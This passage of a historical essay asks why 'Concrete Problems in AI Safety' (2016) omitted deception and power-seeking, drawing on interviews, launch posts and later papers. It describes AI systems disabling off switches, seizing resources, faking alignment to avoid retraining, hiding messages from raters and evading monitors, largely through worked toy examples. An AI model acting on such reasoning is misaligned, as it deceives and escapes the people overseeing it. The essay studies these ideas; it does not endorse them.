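*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discussed shutdown much more dramatically. It cited Omohundro on self-preservation, repeated Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and suggested that its two players could represent humanity and all AI systems combined. Russell was a co-author, as was Pieter Abbeel, who worked at both Berkeley and OpenAI, where Christiano and Schulman worked. The paper appeared online in November 2016, five months after "Concrete Problems", and was published the next year by the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large general AI meeting.

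In the game, a robot wants whatever is good for a particular human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action, and it can take the action at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

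| The robot's choice | Action is good (0.6) | Action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human prevents an expected loss of 4 (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

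The robot defers because it learns something about the action from the human's decision. If lightning switched the robot off 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. In Omohundro's argument, a robot that is sure of its goal treats a person at the switch much as this robot treats lightning, as an obstacle it can learn nothing from.

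The result becomes weaker when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 6 − 10e, which beats the 2 from acting only if e is below 0.4. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good would get 9.8 from acting and 9.9 − 10e from waiting, so it would defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but reached a similar conclusion. They gave the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

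They also pointed out that a robot that is too uncertain is less useful, and that one with another way to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide what to do. The model also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human's interests. A robot with some other aim would have no reason to care what the human's decision revealed about those interests.

Other researchers responded as they would to an ordinary technical problem, by working on the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the game and again found that a robot sure of what the human wants has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

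### A theorem that taking resources pays

The shutdown papers concern one instrumental goal, avoiding shutdown, and ways to remove it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares defended the general claim that AI systems with many different final goals would pursue similar instrumental goals. They called Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments for this claim "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to support them mathematically.

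Their model divides the world into regions. The agent cares what happens in some of them and is indifferent to others, and it can use resources from one region to act in another. They proved that leaving a region alone is not the agent's best strategy if taking the region's resources uses up less than the agent gains by using them elsewhere. Suppose an agent wants only to build fences and doesn't care about a nearby forest. If logging the forest uses 2 units of wood and yields 5, the agent can build more fences by logging it, whatever lives there. If logging uses 6 units, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent should log the forest.

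The theorem assumes an agent that compares every available strategy and picks the best, the assumption that critics of Omohundro had questioned. But its conditions are explicit, and it was available before June 2016, years before the better-known proof about optimal policies. Amodei and colleagues could therefore have discussed power-seeking without relying entirely on informal arguments.

The paper attracted much less attention than the red button did. It was a poster at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI's 2016 conference, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* reports that its author was surprised that anybody had proved the claim even in a toy model, and became slightly more worried about AI as a result. Much later, Thorstad's critique of such results, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, counted it among the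 theorems meant to make the idea of power-seeking precise.

### Formal results and where they appeared

| Document | Venue | Wording on instrumental goals | Treatment of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | AAAI's magazine | Avoiding interruption is "a natural subgoal" | Only agents that manipulate their reward signals |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Main conference | An agent may learn to disable a red button | None |
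| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Main conference | Rational agents have "strong incentives" for self-preservation | One word in a list of complications |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Workshop poster | "Basic AI drives" | Not part of the theorem |
| Taylor and her co-authors | MIRI's own report | "Averting instrumental incentives" | Covert actions and manipulation of overseers |

The drive arguments could be published without formal treatment, since the magazine article contains no theorem and states them more directly than the conference paper by Orseau and Armstrong. The paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a theorem but did not appear at a main conference, though there is no sign that they tried to get it into one. Unlike magazines, conferences expect a definite result, so the mathematics probably helped the two shutdown papers, as it would have helped a paper on any other subject.

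The two main-conference papers on shutdown also offered remedies. A referee who thought Omohundro was wrong could still accept a paper presented as a counter-example to his argument, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that he was right. But this can't fully explain why some papers appeared at main conferences and others at workshops, because *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, also looked for a remedy and appeared at an AAAI workshop. The main-conference papers had authors at DeepMind, Berkeley and OpenAI, while MIRI researchers were prominent in both workshop papers. Affiliation might have mattered, or the MIRI researchers might have preferred workshops for early work, but four papers are too few to tell.

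### Deception fared worse

None of these documents reports a theorem or an experiment on deception, but *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* discusses the subject. The survey is a longer companion to the magazine article, and the Future of Life Institute addressed it partly to potential grant applicants. It repeats the article's passage on natural subgoals almost word for word and adds a section called "Detecting intent to deceive", which applies Bostrom's treacherous turn to a superintelligent system in a secure container. In this scenario, overseers would need to monitor the system's thinking and catch "the first moment when it comes up with the idea of deceiving us".

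The survey is longer than the article on almost everything, so its section on deception doesn't necessarily show that people raised deception with friendly readers and left it out for the wider field. It also covers whether an AI system could escape by radio waves or by talking its keeper into releasing it. Its acknowledgments include Russell, Dewey and Tegmark for their work on the priorities document, so its compilers probably added the section on deception to existing material. If so, nobody cut deception from the article to make it acceptable.

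MIRI's agenda approached deception through Christiano's problem of informed oversight. Taylor gave the example of a system that writes stories for a human reader to score. A system much smarter than its reader might manipulate or coerce the reader into giving a bad story a high score. A weaker one might plagiarise, or hide a message in the text, because hiding a message can take far less computation than finding it. She treated these as problems for people who train systems on human ratings, which made deception seem much closer to ordinary machine learning than it did in scenarios where a contained system plots.

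Shutdown was easier to model than deception. The off-switch game needs one switch, one decision and a few payoffs, whereas a model of deception has to include what the overseer believes and how the agent can change those beliefs. Still, economists had for decades used games in which one player misleads another, so somebody could have written one in which a robot hides its aim. But nobody could yet explain well how training would give the robot that aim. Undeveloped theory is therefore a plausible reason why the technical papers left out deception, but fear of how referees would react would also explain it.

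### What a Google agenda had to lose

A supporter of the audience explanation could accept all this and reply that publishing a narrow theorem is much less risky than publishing a broad agenda. A reader who dislikes Orseau and Armstrong's opening remarks about superintelligence can still check the proof about Q-learning. Readers of an agenda have to trust its authors' judgement about which problems matter, so one item that seems absurd can discredit the others. "Concrete Problems" also needed the goodwill of its authors' colleagues at Google, who around that time saw headlines present a technical paper on learning rules as Google's plan to stop dangerous AI. A section on machines that seek power would have given the press a more dramatic story.

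The reply is partly convincing. Russell's agenda was also broad, but he was a university professor and co-author of the standard textbook. He and his co-authors put the drive arguments in a separate half of the article on long-term research, which a sceptic could skip, and people still called the article anti-AI. However, DeepMind also belonged to Google's parent company, and Orseau published under DeepMind's name.

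Concern for reputation explains the lack of a heading on power-seeking better than it explains why shutdown got only a parenthesis. By June 2016, a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper that defined safe interruption, identified a flaw in a standard algorithm and gave a simple repair. Orseau had also given Amodei and colleagues detailed feedback on their draft. They could have described the warehouse robot in a page without mentioning superintelligence, and it would have seemed no stranger than a robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. They may have thought that other problems mattered more, or that other researchers were already handling interruption well.

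## 2016 to 2026: how the authors have explained the paper

When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, its authors said they wanted safety research to deal with real machine-learning systems. In the conversation Anthropic later filmed with its founders, a speaker who was almost certainly Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, said it was also meant to persuade colleagues to take the subject seriously. This comes close to the audience explanation, but he was speaking at least seven years later, and he was explaining how the paper came to have its particular problems and authors, not why it lacked a section on deception or power-seeking.

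### The launch posts

Google and OpenAI each announced the paper on their own websites. Christiano wrote OpenAI's post, dated 21 June 2016, with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. Olah wrote Google's post, which appeared on 22 June. He began by saying AI would probably be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial for humanity", then complained that most earlier discussion of its risks had been speculative.

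The two posts described the same five problems differently. Olah called them long-term research questions and "minor issues today". Christiano and Brockman called them very practical and mentioned that some were already part of OpenAI Gym, a set of environments for testing systems that learn by trial and error. Both descriptions can be true, because a fault that is a nuisance now, such as a robot shutting its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, could be dangerous in a more powerful machine. Being able to describe the list either way is also convenient for authors whose readers disagree about how urgent the subject is.

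Christiano and Brockman also wrote that many machine-learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today". Ng had made the same objection, so at least one of the six authors had that kind of sceptic in mind when the paper came out. As an example of the field's growing interest in safety, they linked to a recent paper from DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. They didn't give its title, but it was very probably Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents", which MIRI had announced about three weeks earlier. If so, Christiano was publicly recommending research on shutdown while his own paper mentioned the subject only in a parenthesis, so he can't have thought it too embarrassing to mention.

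Both posts are weak evidence of what the authors privately believed, because people who announce a paper on their employer's website usually give reasons that their employer likes. Google sold products that used machine learning and had little reason to alarm its customers. OpenAI used its post to invite other researchers to collaborate.

### Amodei's account in August 2016

Amodei gave a much fuller account in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), published on 31 August. By then he had left Google for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's listeners were also more likely than his colleagues to worry about long-term risk, so he had some reason to stress what he had in common with them.

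Baum asked Amodei how he had become interested in AI safety. Amodei first described speech recognisers, which worked almost as well as people on unaccented American speech but terribly with accents or background noise. He then mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, and systems that learn by trial and error and control physical equipment. He said this was roughly where his interest in safety had started.

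Amodei was already talking to people who worried about superintelligence before he started work on speech recognisers. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that he entered the field when he joined Baidu in late 2014. But Open Philanthropy lists him at a meeting with MIRI in 2013, and *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026), a critical history of AI safety research, refers to a 2014 discussion between him and Yudkowsky.

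He may have meant only the kind of safety the paper covers, and he wasn't hiding the rest, since he brought up Bostrom and Yudkowsky himself a few minutes later. But he began his story with the failures that a machine-learning researcher would find easiest to accept, even though the podcast's listeners didn't need persuading. Someone who habitually introduced the subject this way might well write a paper that did the same, without deciding to leave anything out.

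His reasons for writing the paper also make the omission look fairly natural. He had found machine-learning research on the failures that worried him scattered among unrelated papers, often about one particular application, and much of it was older than the recent advances in neural networks. He wanted to review this work in one place and set out what to do next. He believed that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were building, and that this would better prepare them for the scenarios Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. Somebody who started from the machine-learning literature and updated it would not necessarily arrive at power-seeking, because that argument came from outside the field.

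Amodei said his disagreement with people in AI safety was "more tactical". He cared most about what he called the empirical feedback loop, in which a researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. This scientific preference seems sincere, and he repeated it in his closing remarks. It was also easy to tell both sides, because it could reassure sceptics that he was avoiding speculation without suggesting to people worried about superintelligence that he didn't share their aims.

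His view that Bostrom's scenarios follow from the five problems, in particular side effects and reward hacking, fits some kinds of power-seeking better than others. Suppose a warehouse robot rewarded only for moving boxes takes every forklift in the building, so the other workers can't do their jobs. This harm is a side effect in the paper's sense, because the robot's reward took no account of the other workers. But the robot took the forklifts deliberately, because they help it move boxes, and penalising the harm to the other workers doesn't remove that reason.

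Ten weeks after the paper came out, Amodei publicly discussed deception more directly than the paper had. To explain reward hacking, he compared the robot that hides messes to a dishonest human cleaner who shoves everything into a closet that the employer probably won't check. The paper's robot might have learned to cover a mess without knowing anything about its owner, whereas the cleaner is relying on what the employer will and won't see. Amodei treated this dishonesty as an ordinary case of reward hacking, which supports the explanation that he considered deception part of the five problems, at least when it is a trick for getting reward.

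### A warmer reception than Amodei expected

Amodei, one of the lead authors, told Baum that the response had been "extremely positive", more so than he had anticipated. He had expected a cooler reception even for a paper about vases, mops and hidden dirt. This is some of the best evidence about what the authors expected, which the audience explanation depends on.

The press coverage had surprised him a little. He recalled headlines such as "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", and was pleased that reporters had described serious engineers at work instead of Terminator robots. Some of the coverage came from within the authors' circle. In the conversation that Anthropic filmed, one of the company's founders says he wrote a story about the paper when he was a journalist. He left journalism to work in AI the same year.

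Among AI researchers, Amodei singled out Etzioni, who had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni was praising the authors as well as their questions. He might not have said the same about a list of the same problems from MIRI, although MIRI had worked on several of them for years.

Etzioni's praise doesn't show how he would have reacted to a sixth problem. He might have disliked a section on deception, or accepted one that came with an experiment. Amodei said that people concerned about long-term risk had also responded fairly well, even though the paper concentrated on shorter-term issues. Baum called the paper a clever solution because it appealed to groups that usually disagreed. But he was praising the result, and neither he nor Amodei said that the authors had chosen the five problems to achieve it.

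### "Almost a kind of political project"

That claim came later, in the Anthropic conversation, which was recorded no earlier than 2023 because the founders mention a visit to the White House that year. One of them asks how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came about, and Amodei answers that "Chris knows the story" before giving his own version. Another speaker then describes gathering support at Google Brain. This was almost certainly Chris Olah, Amodei's main co-author, who worked there at the time. A transcript of Anthropic's recording that labels the speakers with letters gives him the same letter as the person who asked the question, but someone who asked for the story is unlikely to have then told it himself.

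He called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said many people didn't take safety seriously, so the goal was to list problems that people agreed were reasonable, often ones already in the literature. The next step was to find credible authors at several institutions. His talks with the 20 researchers at Brain, which he remembered as taking a long time, were part of the same effort.

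Evidence from 2016 supports this memory. Olah's launch post emphasised that the authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Christiano and Brockman wrote that they were particularly excited about the collaboration between institutions. In his interview with Baum, Amodei also described the list as partly a review of existing work. So Olah probably didn't invent the strategy in retrospect, even if he was more willing to call it political once it had succeeded and saying so was less likely to undermine it.

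Choosing problems by consensus can exclude a subject even if nobody tries to suppress it. Suppose Olah had asked 20 colleagues about each topic and kept only those that all 20 found reasonable. If each colleague independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a topic, it would survive 82 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance each, that falls to 12 per cent. Olah may have been far less strict. But a subject that most colleagues would have accepted could still have been a bad choice for a paper meant to unite them, whether or not its authors believed in the danger.

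This is strong evidence for the milder version of the audience explanation, in which the authors chose problems that colleagues would accept. It doesn't establish the strongest version, in which they kept quiet about dangers they believed in. Olah didn't mention anyone proposing a section that was later dropped. He didn't say what, if anything, the 20 researchers had objected to, or whether the list of problems was already complete when he talked to them. If it was, their opinions might have affected only the paper's wording or whether Google allowed its publication.

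Olah added that the paper "hasn't held up that well", because its problems weren't really the right ones. He didn't say which problems would have been right, and he had reasons to be dissatisfied other than the omission of deception. The paper was mostly about agents that learn by trial and error, such as cleaning robots, and by the time he spoke, he and the other founders were working on language models. So the remark doesn't show whether he had argued for a section on deception in 2016 or had never thought of including one.

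Amodei's account differed from Olah's. He joked that he had started the paper to avoid another project, which he had since forgotten. He said that he and Olah decided to write down some open problems, and that because people usually discussed AI safety in an abstruse way, they tried to connect it to the machine learning of the time. He had told Baum nearly the same thing. The two lead authors were in the same room, and neither corrected the other. They may have had both aims from the beginning, with Amodei caring more about research and Olah more about support.

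### What people couldn't say

Later in the conversation, a founder who had come to AI from physics said that AI researchers at the time had seemed to him psychologically damaged by the "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed after the field failed to keep its promises. His impression was that ambitious ideas felt forbidden. He imagined that this had affected talk of safety too, because caring about safety requires believing that AI could become very powerful.

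Amodei agreed. He remembered that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say". He blamed a caution that he thought industry had copied from academic institutions, and said the field took until about 2022 to get over it. Another speaker said that worrying about the harm a technology might do is different from thinking it arrogant to believe the technology will work at all. He thought AI had suffered from too much of the second attitude, and compared it to 1939, when Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of an atomic bomb and Leo Szilard took it seriously.

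Amodei was describing a taboo on ambition, not directly talking about deception or power-seeking, and he had entered the field only at the end of 2014. But a taboo on predicting powerful AI, which by his account was still in force in 2016, could have excluded the two missing subjects while leaving the other five untouched. A robot doesn't need to be powerful to knock over a vase or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, but a system would need to be powerful to outwit its overseers for months or acquire resources on a dangerous scale. This argument is probably the best support that the conversation offers for the audience explanation, although Amodei didn't draw the conclusion himself.

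Amodei's memories also suggest that the field's scepticism may have influenced what he thought of Bostrom's arguments, as well as what he published. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that when he first heard experts argue that larger models would stop improving, he thought he was probably the one who was wrong. In the founders' conversation, he similarly described suspecting that a consensus was mistaken but wondering how he could be right when so many others disagreed. In both cases, other people's disagreement made him less sure of his own view. Both memories are about the growth of AI systems, however, and he might have been more or less confident about their dangers.

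Amodei still cares about how warnings sound. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the least sensible people had come to dominate discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and he thought a backlash had been inevitable. But the essay is about whether humanity will survive powerful AI, so he evidently believes that a writer can discuss extreme dangers and still sound sober. If he also believed this in 2016, a dislike of alarming language would not have been enough to make him leave out deception and power-seeking.

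### Memory and self-interest

The authors had different incentives in 2016 and in the 2020s. When the paper came out, restraint made a researcher look serious, and they emphasised how practical they were. By the time of the founders' conversation, Amodei and Olah ran a company that advertised its concern about the dangers of AI, and it would flatter them to say that they had seen those dangers early and patiently won over a hesitant field. Amodei's stated preference for concrete research is more credible because he expressed it both in 2016 and in the later conversation.

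Olah's remark that the paper chose the wrong problems doesn't make him look particularly good, so the rest of his account is easier to believe. Former colleagues could also contradict him about the 20 conversations. His claim that the paper was nevertheless "a pretty important moment" is harder to check, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without it. Ngo warns that researchers can easily find reasons why their own work was valuable, because the past could have gone differently in so many ways.

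These recollections come from two of the six authors, and the others may have had less at stake. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes Schulman as "sympathetic enough to safety" to have signed the paper but occupied mainly with reinforcement learning. If this colleague's impression from years later is accurate, Schulman might not have had strong opinions about deception to suppress.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a series of lectures in which Christiano gives about even odds of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast as they can. He argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly lie to get them. But he bases this on the recent behaviour of AI models that didn't exist in 2016, so we can't tell from the lectures whether he already believed it then and waited to speak, or was convinced by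 the new evidence.

### Ngo's complaint

Ngo comes closest to turning the audience explanation into an accusation, though he directs it at AI safety researchers in general. He calls "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" an early step towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach, which he thinks went badly wrong. In a passage quoted in the reply *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), he writes that the community "traded off clarity in thinking about AGI for conformity to the ML ontology". AGI means artificial general intelligence, and an ontology here is the set of basic concepts people use to describe a subject. He says he pushed for this himself and now considers it a significant mistake.

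On this view, seeking acceptance kept a few topics out of the paper and may also have narrowed researchers' thinking. Researchers who describe every danger as a fault in a reward function may stop noticing dangers that don't fit the description, such as a system that develops an aim its reward never specified. They would then leave those dangers out without meaning to hide anything. Ngo also places some of the blame on people worried about AI. He thinks they treated informal arguments as far more decisive than they were, which gave machine-learning researchers a good reason to resist them.

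The reply to Ngo expresses doubt that there was a better way to persuade the field. New concepts rarely replace old ones until an experiment favours them, and here the theory arrived many years before the experiments. Physicists had measurements of the speed of light to help choose between Newton and Einstein, but a researcher in 2016 had no comparable result about AI systems that deceive people. If this is right, Amodei and Olah could not have made deception respectable just by including it in their list. They would have needed to show their colleagues a more convincing example than a program that changes the score on an Atari screen.

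## 2017 to 2026: when the same authors took up deception and power-seeking

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, and at least four have since written about deception or power-seeking. Christiano returned to both in 2019, Schulman and Steinhardt in 2021, and Amodei discussed them at length in January 2026. An author who had been waiting for a more tolerant field, a better theory, or AI systems that deceived people should have returned to these topics soon after that change came. The dates can help show which change an author was waiting for, but only partly, because some of the changes came close together.

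### How training could produce a deceiver

Other people developed the theory that was missing in 2016. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, or parameters, to raise its score on an objective that programmers wrote. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if the resulting network pursued an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because one optimiser, the training process, has produced another.

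The two objectives can differ because training measures only how well the network performs. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for red things instead of doors.

Deceptive alignment is the worse case, in which the network has learned what the training objective is and scores well on it to avoid modification. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and its parameters can change only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B immediately, it reaches B only once because training then replaces its objective, whereas going to A in the first two runs preserves that objective and lets it reach B in the last three.

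The result depends on the robot's patience. If it valued each run half as much as the one before, going to B immediately would be worth 1, while waiting would be worth 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 0.44. It would give itself away on the first run. Hubinger and colleagues proposed three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The system's objective extends past the next change to its parameters. Otherwise it has no reason to protect that objective and simply pursues it.
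- The system knows that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what that is. Otherwise it sees no reason to give anything up now.
- The system expects the threat of modification to end. Otherwise it gains nothing by behaving well for a while.

They distinguished between showing that these conditions are possible and showing that they are likely, and said it was unclear when training would encourage the first condition.

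"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) had MIRI's support and shared no authors with "Concrete Problems". But Hubinger and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", for feedback. They also credited him with a distinction their theory relies on, between a system that adopts the training objective as its own and one that merely learns what the objective is. They said that people had already been discussing the subject under the name "optimization daemons", which they wanted to replace. The 2019 paper therefore carefully worked out an idea that was already circulating in a looser form. This makes it less likely that "Concrete Problems" left the idea out because nobody had thought of it by 2016, but it doesn't show how much of it the six authors could have used.

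### Christiano's influence-seekers

Christiano had made a similar argument twelve weeks earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). Before the 2016 paper, he had expected capable AI systems to be good at gaining influence and had worried about how they would use it. In 2019, he explained how training could produce systems that seek influence.

Training tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will also score well, because doing its job well is a good way to get more influence. Designers therefore can't use the score to tell it apart from a system that simply wants to do the job. Christiano thought it was "very plausible" that influence-seekers would appear by default, because many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. However, training changes a system gradually, so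 the system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano also doubted that testing would help much, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. He imagined such systems being useful and harmless for years, with an occasional disaster, such as an automated company running off with the money. He thought the main danger would come when so many systems could fail together that people could not recover.

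All this is much closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn than anything in "Concrete Problems". Yet Christiano said that none of his concerns were novel. He was also writing for forum readers who already worried about AI, as he had on his own blog before June 2016.

The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's phrasing misled readers, who might not realise that his scenarios involved robot armies taking control. A journalist at *Vox* had taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano used this mild word even with readers who wanted blunter language, so the 2016 paper's use of it, under "Penalize Influence", was not necessarily an attempt to soothe sceptics.

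Christiano discussed the subject again in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He described people delegating so much work to AI systems that the systems collectively became more powerful than humanity, and people could no longer undo the change.

### Deception gets a paragraph, power-seeking a sentence

Schulman and Steinhardt returned to the subject in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which they wrote with Carlini and the lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley. The paper was for the same kind of reader as "Concrete Problems". It set out twelve problems in four areas: making systems robust, monitoring them, aligning their objectives with human values, and making the world around them safer. The paper presented the list as a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", with five years of hindsight since the 2016 paper.

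Hendrycks and colleagues discussed deception most fully under the heading "Emergent Hazardous Capabilities". Large models had begun to show abilities that their designers had not planned. GPT-3, a language model that Amodei helped create and OpenAI released in 2020, learned to do arithmetic as it got bigger, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that some future abilities might be hard to monitor. An advanced system might deceive people "not out of malice" but because deception helped it win their approval, and if it could also plan well, it might be skilled at hiding the deception from monitors.

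They had no example of a neural network doing this. They cited simulated organisms that evolved to detect when they were being monitored, play dead, and behave differently afterwards. They also cited Volkswagen, which sold cars designed to get around emissions tests. That scandal broke in September 2015, so Amodei and his co-authors could have used it in "Concrete Problems" nine months later.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed deliberately planting hidden behaviour in a model to test whether a detector finds it, before anyone relies on that detector. They also suggested looking for inconsistencies in what a model asserts, or training it not to state falsehoods. Researchers who tried to remove a model's ability to deceive would still have to check whether it was gone or only better hidden. An appendix includes "Adversaries & Deception" among five general hazards, and six of the twelve problems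 help against it. But this hazard also covers human attackers, so counting all six overstates how much of the agenda is about deceptive AI.

Power-seeking gets far less space, one sentence in a discussion of unintended consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that unintended instrumental goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking sometimes emerge in systems, and that researchers could try to detect and reduce them. The reference list includes the off-switch game and the theorem about optimal policies. NeurIPS had by then accepted the paper containing the theorem, so it would have been hard to argue that the subject was still unpublishable.

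The appendix suggests another reason for the brevity. Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem for tractability and gave unintended consequences the lowest rating. This meant they expected little from even a large research effort, because of conceptual obstacles or because the work needed much more advanced AI. That fits the explanation that nobody could run the experiments. But the rating covers the whole category, including the side effects that the 2016 paper had treated as ready for experiments, so it isn't a rating of power-seeking in particular.

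### What Hendrycks said about his readers

In a comment that Alignment Newsletter published with its summary of the paper, Hendrycks said that he and his co-authors had written for the machine-learning community. They avoided the term "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and kept threats to humanity's survival implicit or called them a "permanent catastrophe". He said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how some of the research could protect people from dangers such as deceptive AI systems, but he wanted to win the community over with interesting problems rather than philosophical arguments.

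His comment also explains what several of the headings were for:

| Heading in the 2021 paper | What Hendrycks told safety readers |
|---|---|
| Representative model outputs | Honest models would avoid many treacherous turns |
| Hidden model functionality | Finding it would also help avoid treacherous turns |
| Anomaly detection | It is indispensable for catching deceptive and rogue systems |
| Translating values into action | Systems theory would motivate "inner optimization" more convincingly |

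The last row is clearly an old idea under a new name. Hubinger and colleagues had already published a theory of "inner optimization". Hendrycks and his co-authors introduced the idea with a maxim from a 1977 book about why organisations fail, "intrasystem goals come first", and observed that a system may pursue something other than its written objective.

In a 2022 post, Hendrycks and a co-author covered much of the same ground for people concerned about human extinction. They explained that much of the academic audience for the 2021 paper "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post gave power-seeking its own entry, "power-averseness". They wrote that AI systems with goals would have reasons to gain and keep power, and that some people would want to build such systems because they would be more useful. They rated the problem as highly important, extremely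 neglected and moderately tractable, with plenty of easy technical work left. They were developing penalties and limits on the power a model could have, much as Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016.

The post also lists objections. Armies and companies might not want an AI that avoids power, and perhaps nothing can overcome the incentive to seek it. Hendrycks gave power-seeking one sentence in the 2021 paper and a full entry in the post, which he wrote about a year later for different readers. He said that readers' attitudes had affected how much the paper discussed. This is almost exactly what the audience explanation predicts.

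Hendrycks's explanation of the later paper's wording is only indirect evidence about 2016. He was not one of the earlier paper's six authors, and Amodei and Olah, who led that paper, had no part in the later one. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both, but they may not have shared all of Hendrycks's reasons for the wording. He was also defending the later paper to people who might have found it too timid, and hearing that the restraint was tactical would have reassured them.

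In 2021, concern about readers' reactions led the authors to shorten and rename the two subjects, but they kept both. Even if the same concern was at work in 2016, it doesn't by itself explain why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had no general warning about power-seeking. Readers may have been more hostile then. But Hendrycks said his own thinking would have been "far more confused" a year earlier, because he needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself. If he is right, authors writing four years before GPT-3 would probably have produced a different list even for the friendliest readers.

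### Steinhardt's doubts

Steinhardt's writing from this time makes it seem less likely that he had been holding back. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, a January 2022 post on his blog, he used deceptive alignment as a thought experiment. He imagined designers training a system to do something such as a backflip, and supposed that the system perfectly optimised some other reward.

He wrote that he usually starts out sceptical of such thought experiments, and that reflecting on how new behaviour emerges in AI systems removes some of his scepticism but not all of it. The rest comes from ways the thought experiments don't match neural networks, and this mismatch was already a reason to doubt Omohundro's argument in 2016.

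In his 2015 essay, Steinhardt warned of an AI system gaining great power but did not mention deception. His 2022 account makes ordinary doubt a good explanation for this, though he was describing a habit of mind, not recalling what he had thought in 2016. In a February 2023 talk, *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) set out to connect failures in existing systems directly to those that people feared in future ones.

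### Amodei still doubts the general argument

Some of Amodei's work after June 2016 continued with the original five problems. Later that year he and Jack Clark described a case of reward hacking in which an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. In 2019 he helped write a benchmark for safe exploration. One would expect this work if he chose the five problems because researchers could test them.

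In "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, Amodei explained the argument that AI would seek power and said what he thought was wrong with it. Unlike Omohundro's version, this argument relies on training. It holds that gaining power helps with nearly all of the varied tasks a model is trained on, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. The model might generalize from this, and either come to want power or reason its way to seeking it whenever it gets a new task. It would then seek power in the real world, at people's expense.

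Amodei called this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. His main objection is that it assumes a model with one narrow goal, which it pursues by calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. That training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve, so the model won't necessarily work out for itself that power would be useful.

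Amodei does accept a more moderate worry. He thinks that models already develop strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that this will become very dangerous once models are powerful enough. A model might rebel because it has read so much science fiction in which AI systems do, or seek power because it has a power-hungry personality rather than because it has calculated that power would help it. But he rejects the claim that such an outcome is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

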